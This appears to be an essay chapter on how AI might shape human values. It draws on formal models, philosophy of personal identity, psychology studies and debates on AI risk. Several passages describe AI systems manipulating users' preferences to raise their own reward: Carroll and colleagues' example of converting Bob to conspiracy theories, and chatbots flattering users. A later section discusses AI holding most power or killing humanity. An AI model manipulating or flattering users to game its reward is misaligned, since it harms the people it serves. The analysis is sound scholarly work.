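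AI could strengthen this effect by pursuing the stated goal more thoroughly. A human recruiter sometimes comes across an unusual job application and realises that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI that scores applications against fixed criteria will be better at finding people who meet them, but also at filtering out the unusual applications that might have changed somebody's mind about the criteria.

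The same could happen in private life. An assistant with a record of Daniel sleeping through a jazz concert would sensibly recommend something else. If assistants suggested most people's hobbies, friends and jobs based on what they already liked, they could make it systematically harder for people to develop new values, even though each suggestion was reasonable. The assistants that Tomašev and colleagues modelled similarly slowed changes in their users' values by relying on outdated information about them. The effect Ammann describes could be worse, because people might lose the habit of looking for anything new.

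### Changing preferences in a formal model

Engineers who train an AI to satisfy people must specify whose satisfaction counts, and when. Carroll and colleagues study the options by adapting the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI chooses an action at each step, the world changes, and the AI receives a reward. The usual version sets the reward with a single fixed formula, but in theirs the formula depends on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

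In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the next step, he is a believer if it showed him the theories and his old self if it left him alone. The old Bob gives the AI 10 points for each step on which it leaves him alone and −100 for each step on which it shows him conspiracy theories. The believer gives it −100 for leaving him alone and 100 for showing him more. Each version of Bob can score every step, including the steps on which he was the other version.

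Suppose there are ten steps and Bob starts as his old self. If the version of Bob who exists at each step scores that step, leaving him alone earns 10 × 10 = 100 points. Converting him loses 100 points on the first step and earns 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. With *H* steps, conversion is the better plan when

$$-100 + 100(H-1) > 10H, \quad \text{so } H > 2.2.$$

An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one state of mind to another but not back. An AI that is rewarded for pleasing people moment by moment, and that plans far enough ahead, will cause the change if the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it.

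If Bob's final self scores every step, conversion scores even higher, because the believer gives each of the ten steps 100 points, for a total of 1,000. The AI would then convert Bob even if there were only one step. If Bob's initial self scores every step, leaving him alone earns 100 and converting him earns −1,000, so the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob started as a believer, the same rule would make the AI keep him a believer forever.

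Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, and find a weakness in each.

| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | What the AI does to the old Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | Converts him | Permits any influence that succeeds |
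| Initial reward | Bob as he starts | Leaves him alone | Can freeze the values he starts with |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him become better than he would have been anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is, if the AI doesn't alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits little except doing nothing |
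| Myopic reward | Bob as he is, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Ignores delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, compared with having no AI | Leaves him alone | Any version can veto an improvement |

ParetoUD is the strictest. The AI may do only what every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing, and among those options it picks one that no other option beats for every version. Bob's old self rates each conspiracy theory 110 points below being left alone, so the AI must leave him alone.

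Several of the other notions also leave Bob alone, but they fail in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An AI that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable. So will an AI that follows the preferences he would have had without the AI, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. A myopic AI will push him into poetry too, and it will also show people clickbait, which attracts them at first but later leaves them disillusioned.

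Carroll and colleagues argue that no ninth rule based only on the scores would get every case right. Their example keeps the same scores but changes the story. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she hates being nudged, but when she is energetic, she is grateful and would want the nudges even on days when she was tired. If her scores are the same as Bob's, any rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

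The argument applies equally to Daniel and Elsa, who could have identical preferences before and after. Three of the tests of endorsement have close counterparts among the eight notions. Approval beforehand resembles initial reward, approval afterwards resembles final reward, and Carroll and colleagues themselves list coherent extrapolated volition under privileged reward. Ammann's test is harder to fit in because, in this model, a person can score what the AI does but can't directly score how one set of preferences turns into another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest removing it.

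The examples are deliberately simple, but real systems have similar incentives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on ratings people give after reading an answer, which is closer to final reward and may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

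### Judging the influence instead of the result

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, rather than aim to satisfy preferences, because preferences change and depend on context. On this view, a general-purpose assistant should try to meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a doctor follows medical ethics instead of doing whatever leaves patients most satisfied.

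This matches how people already handle the problem. A music teacher is allowed to try to make Daniel love jazz and a tax adviser isn't, although neither has a theory of endorsement. But traditional roles developed over generations, and a system that talks privately with hundreds of millions of people every day has a role with no precedent. The people who negotiate its standards will again have to decide how much it may change its users. They may be able to agree on particular rules even if they can't agree on a general answer.

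Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer more specific rules. They assume that AI will inevitably affect what people want and would let it pursue people's well-being only within five constraints. It should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments. She should approve of the result at the end. It should limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences. It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate where they affect what she wants. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

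Elsa would satisfy the approval requirement, since Kanwal and Tran judge approval by the preferences a person finishes with. The limit on influence would protect her by comparing her values with those she would have had under some baseline, such as life without the cult. But the choice of baseline can decide the answer. If Daniel asked an AI to teach him to love jazz and it succeeded, he would have changed a lot compared with having no AI, and perhaps very little compared with having a good human teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest the second comparison for education. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, which is close to Sen's and Nussbaum's point.

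### When every step is endorsed

Even if a test worked for every single change, a long series of changes could still go wrong. *What's Your P(WEIRD)?*, a February 2026 post by an AI alignment researcher who writes as RogerDearnaley, describes a future in which AI does what people want and also makes it easy for them to change what they want. At each step, most people endorse the next change after thinking it over. Eventually their descendants have values that today's people would reject completely, even if they understood them. RogerDearnaley compares this society to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane attached to its own front, and gives a personal guess of roughly 50% for the chance of this outcome.

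In a simple model, small changes that each seem acceptable can add up to a reversal of a person's values. The model represents her values as an arrow and measures the agreement between two sets of values by the cosine of the angle between them. Agreement is 100% if the arrows point the same way and zero if they are at right angles. Suppose each change turns the arrow by 5 degrees. Since cos 5° is 0.996, each new set of values agrees 99.6% with the one before, so there seems little reason to object to any single change. But after 18 turns in the same direction, agreement with the original values is zero, and after 36 the person wants the opposite of what she wanted at the start.

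Turns in random directions do much less damage, because they often cancel out. The average agreement after *n* turns is

$$(\cos 5°)^n,$$

which is still 93% after 18 turns and takes about 180 to fall to a half. So a series of unconnected fashions is less dangerous than a weak pressure that always points the same way. The wish to keep customers engaged could be a pressure of that kind.

A pull back towards the starting point would also help. If the arrow lost 10% of its accumulated angle before each new turn of 5 degrees, it would never end up more than 50 degrees from its start, even if every turn went in the same direction. At 50 degrees, each turn would only replace the 5 degrees just lost. Agreement would stay above 64%. Kiley and Vaisey's evidence that most adults return to a settled baseline suggests that such a pull exists today. RogerDearnaley thinks that human nature exerts a similar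 pull on whole cultures, and that genetic engineering could remove it.

Some people who replied to the post argued that a rational person changes her means but keeps her ends. An AI that shared this view would lock in everyone's ends at once and let the rest change. RogerDearnaley answers that people do choose to change what they want, and often can't say which of their wants are ends. For example, people pay for Ozempic to weaken an appetite that functions as an end in itself. The critic can fairly say that eating was only ever a means to feeling well. This is harder to say of a Christian who wants to become a better Christian, since part of that aim is to care about different things. An AI that tried to lock in Miriam's ends when she was forty would have had to decide whether her pride in bookkeeping was one of them.

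Another reply is that a wise AI would see where the steps were leading and stop them. This is plausible if the AI can foresee the outcome and warns people early. A puzzle about Gandhi shows why timing matters. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to commit murder. He could do a lot of good with the money and would remain almost entirely peaceful, so he might accept. But he would then be slightly less reluctant to take the next pill. Before taking the first pill, he can protect himself by making a binding promise to stop after a certain number.

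If the warning comes at the tenth step, the values of the people who hear it have already turned 50 degrees. The destination will alarm them less than it would have alarmed their ancestors, and an AI that serves the people alive at the time has no obvious reason to defend their ancestors' values. RogerDearnaley expects that AI would by default adjust itself to people's new values after each change. The danger would be smaller if humanity split into many groups that changed in different ways, since each thing worth keeping might then survive in at least one of them.

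The limits that Kanwal and Tran propose could break the chain, though perhaps not as they intend. They describe one limit as a cap on how far a person's preferences may shift in a single step, but their formula caps the distance between her preferences and the baseline at every moment. If the baseline is no change and the cap is 5 degrees, the AI could turn her values 5 degrees in one direction and no further. The formula also compares average outcomes. If the AI were equally likely to turn her values left or right at each step, the average would never move, and the rule would let her values drift any distance.

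A more direct solution is to give the starting person a veto. Suppose society may adopt only values that agree at least 80% with the original ones. Values could then move up to 37 degrees from where they started, so a chain of 5-degree turns in one direction would have to stop after seven. The rule would block an eighth turn away from cruelty as well as one towards it. If the prejudiced man's ancestors had made the same rule, his values would still be within 37 degrees of theirs. A less rigid rule would let the starting person hear a fair account of each change before deciding, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest for copies of an AI. She might then accept much more than 37 degrees of change, but whoever wrote the account would have a good deal of influence over how much she accepted.

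## What if you, or the people you know, came to care about different things?

Giving Miriam at forty a veto over Miriam at fifty treats them almost as two people, one of whom needs protection from the other. This matters because we usually let an adult change her own mind but not overrule somebody else.

### Would it still be you?

"The same person" can mean the same individual, or it can mean someone very similar. Identical twins are very similar, but they are two individuals. Miriam has changed a lot between forty and fifty, but she still has the same passport and debts, so for legal purposes she is the same individual.

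In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argued that the first kind of sameness involves less than most people assume. He compared a person to a nation. Once we know what happened to the English people and their political system at the Norman Conquest, there is nothing left to find out about whether one nation ended and another began. On his view, a person's survival likewise consists in links between her mind at different times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a trait of character.

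Parfit called having these direct links "connectedness". It comes in degrees, because there can be more or fewer links and they can be stronger or weaker. "Continuity" requires only an unbroken chain of them. A woman may remember nothing about a day twenty years ago, yet be continuous with the person who lived through it, because on every day since then she remembered the day before. If she kept 95% of her links from each year to the next and lost the rest at random, the chain would stay unbroken, but she would have 60% of the original links after ten years and 13% after forty.

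Many people feel that identity can't be a matter of degree. If a person will be in pain tomorrow, it seems that either I will feel that pain or I won't, however much my values change overnight. Parfit answers that we can imagine a future person linked to me to any degree, from completely to not at all. It is hard to believe that at some point along that range, losing one more memory would end my existence.

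Miriam is more strongly connected psychologically to her earlier self in some ways than in others, so connectedness alone doesn't yield a single answer about whether she survived. She remembers the hymns and the bookkeeping perfectly well, but she has dropped most of her plans for later life and lost much of her character. Parfit would say that once we know this, there is nothing more to know about whether she survived.

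That may not comfort Miriam at forty. Parfit quotes Marcel Proust on how we dread losing our friends, and dread it more when we think that one day we might "not feel it as a grief at all". Proust calls this a real death of the self. But Parfit's theory can also make such a change less frightening. In 1971 he suggested that believing in an all-or-nothing self makes the thought of ageing and death more depressing. If survival comes in degrees, Miriam would lose part of what matters to her in surviving and keep the rest.

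### What makes someone seem like a different person

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested which changes matter most to ordinary people when they judge whether someone is still the same person. In one experiment, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who needs new brain tissue after a car crash, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average was 2.3 if he thought and acted as before, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

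In another experiment, 209 people rated how much a pill that removed one trait would change someone. Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change altered his "true self". The average ratings were similar.

| What changes | Effect of a pill | Effect in an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
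| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Removing someone's religious piety scored 52%, compared with 36% for removing the wish to be a doctor. By these ratings, losing her faith would change Miriam more than losing a career ambition. The general result seems solid, since FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies lists a successful replication from 2025 in its entry *The essential moral self*. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) found that widely shared moral beliefs matter more to identity than controversial ones, so a friend who stopped caring about other people's suffering would seem more changed than one who switched sides on abortion.

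Imagined cases may be a poor guide to how people react when someone they love changes. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore surveyed 248 relatives and friends of people with one of three diseases. Three-quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and self-restraint, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly damages movement. Participants rated how much the patient still seemed the same person underneath on a five-point scale. The average was 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 4.2 for ALS, although the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally.

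The researchers then estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. An extra standard deviation of moral change was associated with 0.73 standard deviations more change in perceived identity. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no detectable effect. Relationships also deteriorated more when the patient had changed morally, and the feeling that the patient had become someone else accounted for nearly all of that link.

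The result for memory is weaker than it looks. The main analysis measured memory loss with one question and moral change with fifteen traits, and a cause tends to look less important when it is measured roughly. When the researchers analysed the 114 Alzheimer's cases separately, using five questions about memory, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The 0.28 could be due to chance, but it isn't good evidence that memory doesn't matter. Another weakness is that the same people rated the symptoms and the patient's identity, at one point in time. A wife who already felt that she was living with a stranger might have judged her husband less loyal and less kind because of that feeling.

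Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that studies like these measure similarity. When people say that Jim isn't the same person, they mean that he has become very different, not that he is literally someone else. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) replied that people really do treat moral goodness as the quality that defines a person. Starmans and Bloom are probably right about what most participants meant, but the distinction matters less to a family than to a philosopher. Miriam's children miss what she was like, even though they know she is the same person.

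People's own values also affect whether they think someone has been lost. *One—But Not the Same* describes a 2015 finding by Kevin Tobia that people are more inclined to call someone the same person after a moral improvement than after a moral decline. According to PCI Registered Reports, people also tend to attribute good changes to a person's "true self", and they judge what is good by their own moral views. Researchers replicated that finding in 2025, though the effect was about half as large. So when someone converts to a religion, her new congregation may believe that she has become her true self, while her old friends believe that the person they knew is gone. Neither reaction is good evidence of whether she changed for the better.

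### Should you hold your later self to your present values?

Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized a simpler version of the puzzle about Gandhi and the million dollars. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows it would probably lead him to kill people, and he doesn't want anyone killed. He would be pleased with the result afterwards, but that doesn't change his decision, because he judges the pill's consequences, like those of any other choice, by what he cares about now.

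This is a strong argument for protecting one's present values, and a mother has the same reason to refuse to become indifferent to her children. But it doesn't show that anyone's present values are right. If Gandhi had taken the pill, he would refuse the antidote for the same reason. The example is also persuasive partly because he would kill people, and a pill that made him prefer chess to spinning cotton would be much less alarming.

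In Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

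In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document. Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it. An exception is when something clouds the recipient's judgement, as when a smoker begs for a cigarette after asking a friend to withhold them. But the husband is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man, and he is no longer there to release her.

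Many readers sympathise with the wife, but her case is weaker if we reverse the story. Suppose the young man despises the peasants and makes her promise never to let him give them anything. At fifty he pities them and asks her to release him from the promise. Hardly anyone would want her to refuse, although he has changed just as much. We probably sympathise with her in the original story partly because we approve of the young man's ideals, and partly because the peasants stand to lose their land.

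Earlier selves don't usually have special authority. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who longed for years to play in a band but now cares only about physics. When friends invite her to join their band, few people would say she must accept for the sake of her younger self. If Blandine at twenty can't bind herself at thirty, it is hard to see why Miriam at forty should bind herself at fifty.

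Temporary commitments avoid much of this problem. Some people recovering from alcohol addiction take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. Its effect can last for up to two weeks after the last pill, so it protects them from a passing urge to drink but not from a lasting change of mind. Similarly, a person who feared sudden changes in her values could arrange a year's delay before any irreversible edit to her mind. That seems reasonable for changes that mainly affect her. If a change would put other people in danger, as in Gandhi's case, the argument for a lasting commitment is stronger.

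### Can you rationally choose to become someone else?

Sometimes we have to make a choice knowing that it will probably change our values. Having a child is the usual example. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't make such choices in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one we would like best. A childless person can't know what it will be like to love her own child, and becoming a parent may also change the standards by which she judges it. Paul compares this to deciding whether to become a vampire when all the vampires you know say it's wonderful.

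Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become. But you could also ask other people. If nine in ten people like you who became parents are happy with their choice, that is useful evidence even if you can't imagine their lives. Paul replies that letting statistics overrule your own sense of what matters would mean giving up responsibility for your life. That seems too strong, since we rely on other people's experience in many important decisions. A better reply, suggested by the vampire example, is that everyone giving the advice has already changed. At fifty, for example, Miriam would recommend her life to her forty-year-old self.

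Even if you can reliably predict that you will be glad of a choice, that may not be enough reason to make it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah can conceive a child now, while she has a virus that would probably give the child cancer at about forty, or wait three months until the risk has passed. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she had it. But she will also be glad if she waits, so her future gladness is no reason to conceive now.

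Agnes Callard, whose "proleptic" reasons could explain why Daniel kept going to jazz concerts, thinks Paul portrays these changes as too sudden. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard describes people who acquire a value gradually, by working at it for years, and who are therefore partly responsible for who they become.

On this account, learning to love music differs in an important way from taking a pill that makes you love it by tomorrow morning, because the pill skips the stages at which a learner could discover that her first impression was wrong. The main difficulty is that the impression may be wrong without her ever discovering it. Callard justifies a person's early efforts by the value she eventually comes to see, but a committed cult member like Elsa would say that she had come to see one too.

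Pettigrew's method is more precise. In a post for Open for Debate, he suggests that a person should treat herself as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the whole group by taking a weighted average of how much the different selves would value each option.

Take Pettigrew's example of Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she would value police work at 2 and conservation work at 6. If she joins the police, she expects to grow used to following orders and eventually to value the job at 18. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. Let *w* be the weight she gives her later self, with the rest going to her past and present selves. Police work then scores

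$$2(1-w) + 18w = 2 + 16w,$$

and conservation scores 6 whatever the weight. She should join the police if *w* is more than a quarter. With a weight of 0.2, police work scores only 5.2, but with a weight of 0.4 it scores 8.4.

Pettigrew uses Parfit's idea of connectedness to decide how much weight each self should get. A later self should usually count for less if she shares fewer of your memories and beliefs, or if her values are further from yours. A past self may deserve some weight if you have benefited from her sacrifices. For example, if Miriam at fifty lives on money she saved at forty, she might owe something to her younger self. *The Just Soul* (2014) compares being the same person as someone to being their relative. Both affect what you owe them, but neither puts your treatment of them outside morality.

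The main objection is that the sums need a common scale for selves who value different things, and there may not be one. If the later Aneri's 18 were worth only 9 on her present scale, the threshold for *w* would rise from 25% to 57%. Pettigrew discusses several ways to construct a scale, but people who disagree about the right one could reach opposite decisions. The result can also depend on how much detail Aneri uses to describe the outcomes. Pettigrew's remedy is to include every detail that any of her selves would ever care about, which is hard to do when some of those selves don't exist yet.

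Giving less weight to selves with distant values also favours staying as you are. The rule helps in Pettigrew's case of Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows he will grow less generous. The more strongly his older self objects, the further that self's values are from Fernando's, so the less the objection counts. This works only if the weight falls at least as fast as the objection strengthens. A cruel man could also use the same rule to discount the kinder person he might become.

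### When other people change and you don't

People are unlikely to all change at once. Some would edit their motives as soon as they could, others would change gradually over years of conversations with AI, and a few would refuse both. Those who refused would keep their values but might lose much of what they valued. Someone who loves long family dinners, for example, may find it hard to go on loving them if nobody else wants to come.

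Refusing could also become harder as more people changed. Suppose a treatment makes people love their work more than anything else, and ten colleagues are considering it. One would take it whatever the others did. Another would take it if one person already had, a third if two had, and so on. All ten end up taking it, although nine wouldn't have done so alone. But if the second colleague had waited for two others, only the first would have taken it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model like this in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a similar one doesn't. It suggests that a group's values could change completely even if most of its members hadn't wanted much change at first.

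Groups can resist this pressure by deciding together which changes to accept. Amish communities do this with new technology, and often reject inventions they expect to weaken family and church life. But many also shun members who leave after baptism, so an agreement to stay the same protects people who want to keep their values but is hard on anyone who comes to reject them.

Recovery from addiction shows that when one person changes and their friends don't, the change can be painful even if it is plainly good. People who stop drinking often have to avoid friends who still drink. Those friends may miss them and feel judged, and some may try to draw them back. Sparing their feelings would not have been a good reason to keep drinking, so the hurt to the people left behind doesn't by itself show that a change was a mistake.

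Their grief can still be real. The family therapist Pauline Boss coined the term "ambiguous loss" for losses without a clear ending, including when someone is physically present but seems psychologically gone. In *Navigating dementia care*, a study of families in Lima, one woman said of her loving and respectful husband that "all of a sudden, he changed completely". Some Orthodox Jewish families have held mourning rituals for a child who converted to another religion, although the child was alive and perhaps happy.

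Like a convert whose family mourns them, Miriam might be insulted if her children behaved as if she had died, especially as she probably feels like the same person. Even people with dementia often feel that way, according to *Coming to terms with a changing everyday life with dementia*, which followed people diagnosed while they were still working. Relatives may see things differently. In *The Impact of Dementia on the Self*, Harris, Baird and colleagues (2021) asked 201 people about imagined memory failures. On average, they thought that they or their partner would remain the same person more fully than a parent would. If the same is true of changes in values, Miriam's children may be quicker than she is to conclude that their mother has gone. But they can grieve for the relationship they had without deciding that she is no longer the same person.

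### What would you owe them?

Many people seem to feel that they owe less to someone who has changed, but the evidence is mixed. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (*The moral self and moral duties*, 2020) asked 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of someone they loved and a stranger. Both patients were now dying, and there was only enough medicine to cure one. When the operation had destroyed both patients' memories, 5% of participants said they would save neither, compared with 23% when it had destroyed their consciences. Most participants still chose to save the patient with their loved one's brain.

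In a second experiment, 288 people chose which patient, if either, to take home and care for. 32% chose neither when the patients had lost their consciences, 28% when they had lost their memories, and 16% when their minds were unchanged. The first two figures are too close to show a real difference. In any case, people may think they owe less to someone without a conscience because he might be dangerous, rather than because he has become a different person. That reason wouldn't apply to Miriam, who is neglectful but not cruel.

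The hardest cases are those in which someone asked you to protect a value they no longer hold. Doctors and families already face such cases with advance directives, in which people say how they want to be treated if they lose the ability to decide. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to be one of the happiest people her visitor had ever met. He asked what doctors should do if she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. He thought they should respect it, because people care about the shape of their whole lives and not only about how they feel at the time. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing that Margo now has a life she enjoys and that the woman who signed the directive couldn't have known what that life would be like.

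Courts have decided similar cases. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may carry out a written request for euthanasia from a patient whose dementia is too advanced for her to confirm it. Such directives generally take effect only when a person can no longer decide for herself, and someone who still can is free to cancel them. By that standard, Miriam at fifty has the right to decide, because although her values have changed, she understands her situation and can explain what she wants. Treating her as incompetent because her family dislikes her choices would set a dangerous precedent, since families have often called children incompetent for leaving their religion.

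But some of her earlier requests still count, even if we respect her decisions now. Suppose that at forty she made her son promise to keep calling her even if she stopped answering, and to withhold her savings if she ever left the church. He should keep the first promise unless she clearly tells him to stop, because the calls are a small burden and give her a way back if she ever wants one. He should break the second, because keeping it would mean using her own money to force her into a religion she no longer believes in. He could still keep her hymn book and, if she asked, tell her what she used to love about it.

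A promise that protects other people is different. If Miriam had put money in trust for a grandchild's education and later wanted it back for herself, her son would have a good reason to refuse, because the grandchild's claim doesn't depend on whether Miriam is still the same person. Likewise, the Russian peasants' claim to the land may be a better reason for the wife to keep her promise than the disappearance of the young man she married.

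## Is change among humans a lesser worry than AI with different values?

Many people would rather leave the world to grandchildren who had lost interest in family and religion, as Miriam has, than to machines that never cared about either. Robin Hanson doubts that they have a good reason for this preference. In 2023, he argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, and that our descendants would come to seem alien to us even without AI.

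### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts from three premises. Humans are culturally plastic, so people raised in different societies can value very different things. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change. And past trends and economic theory both suggest that this change will become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If all three are true, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours. AI researchers call an AI "unaligned" when its goals aren't the ones people want it to have, and Hanson applies the same word to these descendants.

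Some of them may be alive at the same time as us. If culture also changed fifty times faster, a woman who was thirty when the speed-up began would, by the age of eighty, have seen as much change as 2,500 years would bring at today's rate. That is more time than separates us from Aristotle. She would share the world with people who were about as foreign to her as we would be to him, and more powerful than her. Hanson hopes that people like her could retire and live off their investments, but he doesn't think this is assured.

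The first premise is well supported. The second is weaker, since American opinion on same-sex marriage changed very fast while the economy grew slowly, and generations don't replace each other any faster when the economy booms. The third leaves open what would cause the speed-up. A world economy growing 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. At fifty times that pace it would double in less than six months, but human workers take about eighteen years to grow up. Growth that fast would almost certainly need either AI or "ems", computer copies of human brains, which Hanson has written a book about. So the choice he describes may be between AI and ems, which would leave out most people's grandchildren.

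Hanson made a similar point in his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that their case for expecting AI to kill us proves too much. He divides all future creatures into a small "us" and a big, changed "them". If nobody can predict what "they" will want, and "they" will be stronger than us, the same reasoning implies that "they" will kill us even if "they" are human.

A commenter answered with an analogy about engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but engineers can change a design without ruining it because they choose changes that serve their goals. Random changes would ruin it. Similarly, good things can last if beings who care about them deliberately create others who care too. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky and Soares, but it doesn't make human drift safe, because human culture resembles the random changes more than the engineering if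 nobody is steering it.

### Has anyone ever chosen the future?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, points out that humanity has never had much control over its future, although people who worry about AI often say it could lose that control. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery, epidemics and stricter social hierarchies would follow. He argues that "no generation ever really gets to choose the future" as long as competition is strong or societies drift at random.

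Garfinkel suggests three clearer worries: people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, they might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future. All of these could happen even if every AI did roughly what its users intended. Similarly, the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear weapons under international control, failed because of politics, not because the weapons were badly designed.

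AI could still be worse than earlier upheavals. Garfinkel thinks its results could be much worse by our values than farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers. One person who replied to him also noted that people can lose the potential to control their future even if they have never used it. If AI is about to settle who controls the future, this could be people's only opportunity to control it.

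Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, expects values to drift wherever there is variation and some variants spread more than others. Life changed in this way long before humans existed. If he is right, building AI that shares our values might only delay their loss. One objection is that drift in people's values wouldn't affect the outcome if AI systems held nearly all the power and were determined to protect human values. That seems right, but such systems would be enforcing a lock-in. Barnett warns that a worldwide regime strict enough to stop cultural, biological and artificial evolution might be worse than drift.

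Past drift may also have been larger than we notice. Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, discussed this in the comments on Armstrong (2018), *The limits of corrigibility*, a post about keeping AI under its users' control. Dai imagined an honest AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to discuss whether its user should value something new. Although it answers all her questions truthfully, it convinces her of something wrong. Dai worried that small errors like this could grow into large ones.

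Christiano asked whether AI would cause much worse value drift than other technologies do. Dai thought it would, because superintelligent AI would probably come to mediate nearly all contact between people. Christiano replied that over the last few centuries, new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion had plausibly caused more value change that people wouldn't endorse than AI will.

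Nobody has measured either effect, and Christiano was comparing centuries of change with something that could take years. He was also assuming an aligned AI that tries to limit its influence, so his comparison is weak evidence about an AI with different values. He expected both kinds of drift to be positive on average, except that each uses up a chance to let our values develop in the way we would most endorse.

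### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as an enemy because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the accusation seriously but replies that some differences are worth fearing, and that it isn't prejudice to keep a man out of power because he likes murdering people.

Carlsmith also thinks Hanson says too little to show that AI values will be familiar. Hanson expects companies to design AI systems for jobs that people now do, and laws and incentives to restrain the systems as they restrain us. But an AI could do a bookkeeper's job without sharing a bookkeeper's values, and laws may not restrain AI systems that hold most of the military and economic power.

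Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson is right about humans, and that even without any AI, our descendants' values would drift until they cared only about something like making paperclips, in a world we would find worthless. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to try to prevent this drift, and as much reason as before to worry about AI.

People could prevent such drift without freezing today's values, by leaving room for any change they would endorse on reflection. Preventing it also needn't involve brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. The example wouldn't fit Miriam, and Carlsmith admits that it fits AI less well, since developers train a model by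 repeatedly altering one that already exists.

Hanson asks whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us share their values. We are, but Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, since almost any being is glad of whatever process gave it its values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad of our carelessness.

He proposes asking whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more like them. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. If we could explain to him why that was wrong, and he came to agree, preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. In that case, the Greeks were right not to make us more like them, and we might have a similar reason to trust our descendants.

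Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed and puts more weight on competition, chance and new technology. If he is right, the Greeks might reject our values however long they reflected. Following their example would then mean accepting a future that would horrify us even after we fully understood it. Hanson would need to explain why we should accept it.

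He could perhaps appeal to fairness. We benefited from the freedom that earlier generations left us, so we may owe some freedom to the next. That seems a good reason not to control our descendants too tightly. But it would also apply to a generation that was going to love cruelty, unless we made an exception. We would have to use our own values to decide which exceptions to make.

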